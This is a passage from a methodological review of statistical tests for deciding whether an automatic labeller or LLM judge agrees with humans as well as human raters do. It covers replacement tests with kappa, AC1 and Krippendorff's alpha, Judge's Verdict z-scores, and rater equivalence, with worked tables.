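Kljajic and colleagues compared nine such tests on simulated raters. Each simulated dataset had 30 raters, of whom between 1 and 29 were experts who followed the true labels closely. The others marked too many seizures, marked too few, or made errors in no particular direction. Each rater took the program's place in turn, with the other 29 as the panel, and a good test was one that the experts would pass and the other raters would fail.

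Each score below is the share of raters that the test classified correctly, with more weight on datasets with more experts. A test that passed everyone would score 0.656. The ratios are non-seizure samples per seizure sample.

| Test | Biased raters, 1:1 | Biased raters, 25:1 | Undirected errors, 1:1 | Undirected errors, 25:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in Fleiss' kappa | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
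| Average change in AC1 | 0.993 | 0.848 | 0.991 | 0.802 |
| Kappa, must pass against most raters | 0.882 | 0.926 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Kappa, must pass against all raters | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.731 |
| Kappa, must pass against any one rater | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Program–majority kappa against human kappa | 0.884 | 0.842 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Pairwise comparison using phi | 0.660 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.658 |

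Kappa and AC1 did equally well on balanced labels, but AC1 did much worse when seizures were rare. AC1 is high for raters who rarely find seizures, so replacing an expert with such a rater hardly lowers it.

The choice of rule mattered as much as the choice of measure. Many experts failed when they had to pass against every other rater, but nearly everyone passed when they needed to pass against only one. Nearly everyone also passed the pairwise test with phi, although phi itself handles rare labels well. The pairwise test sets its margin by the largest differences among the human raters, so it is very lenient when those raters differ widely.

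The comparison with the majority vote is too lenient because a majority is less noisy than an individual. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of yes/no items, but a program that is right only 84% of the time would also agree with their majority on 82%. The test also passes any program whose confidence interval overlaps the human one, which is more likely with less data because the intervals are wider.

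These results favour the version that averages the change in Fleiss' kappa, but the simulation's assumptions suit it. The simulated experts really were more accurate than the other raters, and the researchers generated each time sample independently, whereas real seizures last for many samples. Even this version rejected fewer inaccurate raters when the panel contained few experts, and no test based on agreement can identify good raters if most of the panel is bad.

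Kljajic and colleagues also tested a real seizure detector from 2019. The detector failed because the average change in kappa had a 5th percentile of −0.176, below the limit of −0.077, but it passed the comparison with the majority vote. An earlier study using another criterion had also found it non-inferior to experts. Because the result depends on the test, a claim that a program performs "at expert level" means little unless it specifies which test was used.

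### Equivalence testing on Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha allows the same replacement when people have labelled different items. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, combined alpha with two one-sided tests. They replaced each person in a group with GPT-4o mini, recalculated alpha on resampled items and compared the average with the human group's alpha. They set the limit for the tests at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who had labelled the same items.

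He and colleagues used 100 films from MovieLens, which people had rated from 1 to 5, and 100 political statements from PolitiFact, which crowdworkers had rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale. The groups had 19 people for the films and 43 for the statements. As a control, they replaced people with random labels. Passing requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the table shows the larger one.

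| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements. The PolitiFact figures don't support the conclusion by He and colleagues that the model can imitate people's tastes better than their fact-checking. Replacing a person with the model left alpha almost unchanged, and random labels came closer to passing than the model did.

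One reason is that a single member has little influence on a large group. He and colleagues show that the change in alpha is inversely proportional to the number of people. With 43 people, only about one pair in 22 includes the replaced member. A rater whose labels had nothing to do with the statements would lower alpha by about 5%, from 0.098 to 0.093. This drop is far smaller than the limit of 0.034.

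The limit was also unstable. Over ten runs, its standard deviation on PolitiFact was 0.030, almost as large as its average. The model probably failed because the limit was close to zero in some runs, not because the model's labels stood out.

Another problem with the p-values is that the formula treats each resample as a separate observation, even though resampling the same 100 items more often adds no information about the model. On MovieLens, p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose, which He and colleagues interpreted as greater stability. A sounder method would take the interval directly from the resampled differences and check whether it lies within the limit.

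The model labeled the political statements differently from people. It avoided "true" and "false" and mostly chose the middle category. A simple comparison of how often people and the model used each label shows this difference, but the difference hardly affects alpha.

### Judge's Verdict and agreement above the human level

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators and each judge compared every answer with a correct one and scored its accuracy. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges reached. The researchers then calculated

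z = (judge's average kappa with the three people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
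| Qwen3 30B | 0.846 | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Fails |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Fails |

Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. Han and colleagues put both kinds in their top tier but classify them separately, because their test checks whether a judge can be told apart from the human annotators, and one that agrees with people unusually well would stand out. They suggest that such a judge may be more reliable than a single person, or that it may follow the most common view and miss reasons for disagreement.

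An accurate judge should agree closely with people. In the example above, people agree with each other on 82% of items but would agree with a perfect judge on 90%. A judge that repeats people's mistakes can score just as high, so the score alone doesn't show whether a judge is accurate or repeating those mistakes. When z is high, it is sensible for most users to check a sample of the judge's labels rather than prefer a judge with a z near 0.

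The z-score also depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, since three people form three pairs. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.77 and the human average is 0.80. If the three human kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, z is −1.8 and the judge fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, z is −0.4 and it passes. A panel with one poor member therefore makes the test easier. The calculation also doesn't take into account the number of items, so z doesn't measure statistical significance.

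The published results contain an inconsistency that affects which judges pass. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between people as 0.801, but Qwen3 30B's z of −0.04 implies an average of about 0.78. They explain that the human average varies with the judge in the group, yet their formula for it uses only the three people's labels. If the average were 0.801 for every judge, none of the four super-consistent judges would have a kappa more than 0.012 above it.

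### Rater equivalence

A manager may find it easier to interpret a number of people than a z-score. Resnick and colleagues define a program's rater equivalence as the smallest panel whose combined label scores as well as the program. The calculation, which builds on their method of scoring against one rater at a time, works as follows:

1. Set aside one person's labels for scoring.
2. Combine the labels of k other people, for example by majority vote, and score the result against the labels set aside.
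3. Repeat with different people and average the scores.
4. Do this for several values of k. The resulting line is called the power curve.
5. Score the program in the same way and find the panel size at which the curve reaches its score.

Suppose again that people are right 90% of the time on yes/no items, with independent errors.

| Panel | Majority is right | Agreement with one other person |
|---|---|---|
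| 1 person | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 people | 97.2% | 87.8% |
| 5 people | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with one other person on 86% of items. A panel of two people who break ties at random agrees with another person on 82% of items, the same as a single person does, and a panel of three agrees on 87.8%. Interpolating between these two panels gives 86% at about 2.7 people, so the judge is as good as a panel that has three members for 70% of items and two for the rest.

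The curve flattens as panels grow, so a small error in the score can greatly change the estimated number of people. With 500 items, the judge's measured agreement could easily be anywhere from 83% to 89%, which corresponds to 2.2 to 4.8 people. Resnick and colleagues show that the flattening also biases the estimate upwards when there are few items. The number of raters limits the result too. If three people labelled each item, the largest possible panel has two members, and a program that scores higher than that panel can only be reported as equivalent to at least two people.

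A poor method of combining the panel's labels makes the program look stronger than it should relative to the panel. Resnick and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses the other items in the dataset to estimate how likely the next person is to choose each label. They prove that no other method gives the panel a better score on cross-entropy, a measure that rewards accurate probabilities.

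### The annotator that always answers "no"

The 100-item panel shows how much depends on the measure of agreement inside each test. When the annotator that always answers "no" replaces one employee, the panel's average pairwise agreement falls only from 0.94 to 0.92. But the share of "yes" labels also falls, from 9% to 6%, which raises chance agreement from 0.836 to 0.887. Fleiss' kappa therefore drops about as far as alpha did under the alt-test's successor:

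(0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63

(0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

| Test | Result | Does the annotator pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams' index | 0.91/0.94 = 0.97, interval 0.92 to 1.02 | Yes, if an interval that contains 1 is enough |
| Individual equivalence index, five-point limit | Gap of 3 points | Not with 100 items, but with 1,000 |
| Replacement, measured with AC1 | Falls from 0.93 to 0.91 | Yes, if the limit is above 0.02 and there are enough items |
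| Replacement, measured with Fleiss' kappa | Falls from 0.63 to 0.29 | No |
| Rater equivalence, measured with accuracy | 0 people | No |

The annotator that always answers "no" has a rater equivalence of 0 because it gives the same answers as a panel with no members, which defaults to the most common label, "no". This score shows that the annotator is useless, but rater equivalence doesn't remove accuracy's bias against judges that flag many items. On the company's 1,000 responses, Judges A and B were both less accurate than this annotator, so both would have a rater equivalence below 1.

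Vanbelle and Albert correct for chance differently, using the coefficient (p_o − p_e) / (p_m − p_e), where p_m is the highest agreement with the group that any rater could reach. For this annotator, p_o and p_e are both 0.91, so the coefficient is 0.

A test that puts the annotator in a human's place therefore has the same weaknesses as the measure of agreement it uses, including when that measure is kappa. The two tax-law experts described earlier, who gave nearly every summary a 5 for form, have a Fleiss' kappa of −0.12 on the counts inferred there. Replacing one of them with a program that always answers 5 would raise kappa to −0.04 or −0.08, depending on which expert is replaced. A replacement test would pass this program because the experts show no agreement beyond chance that the program could lower.
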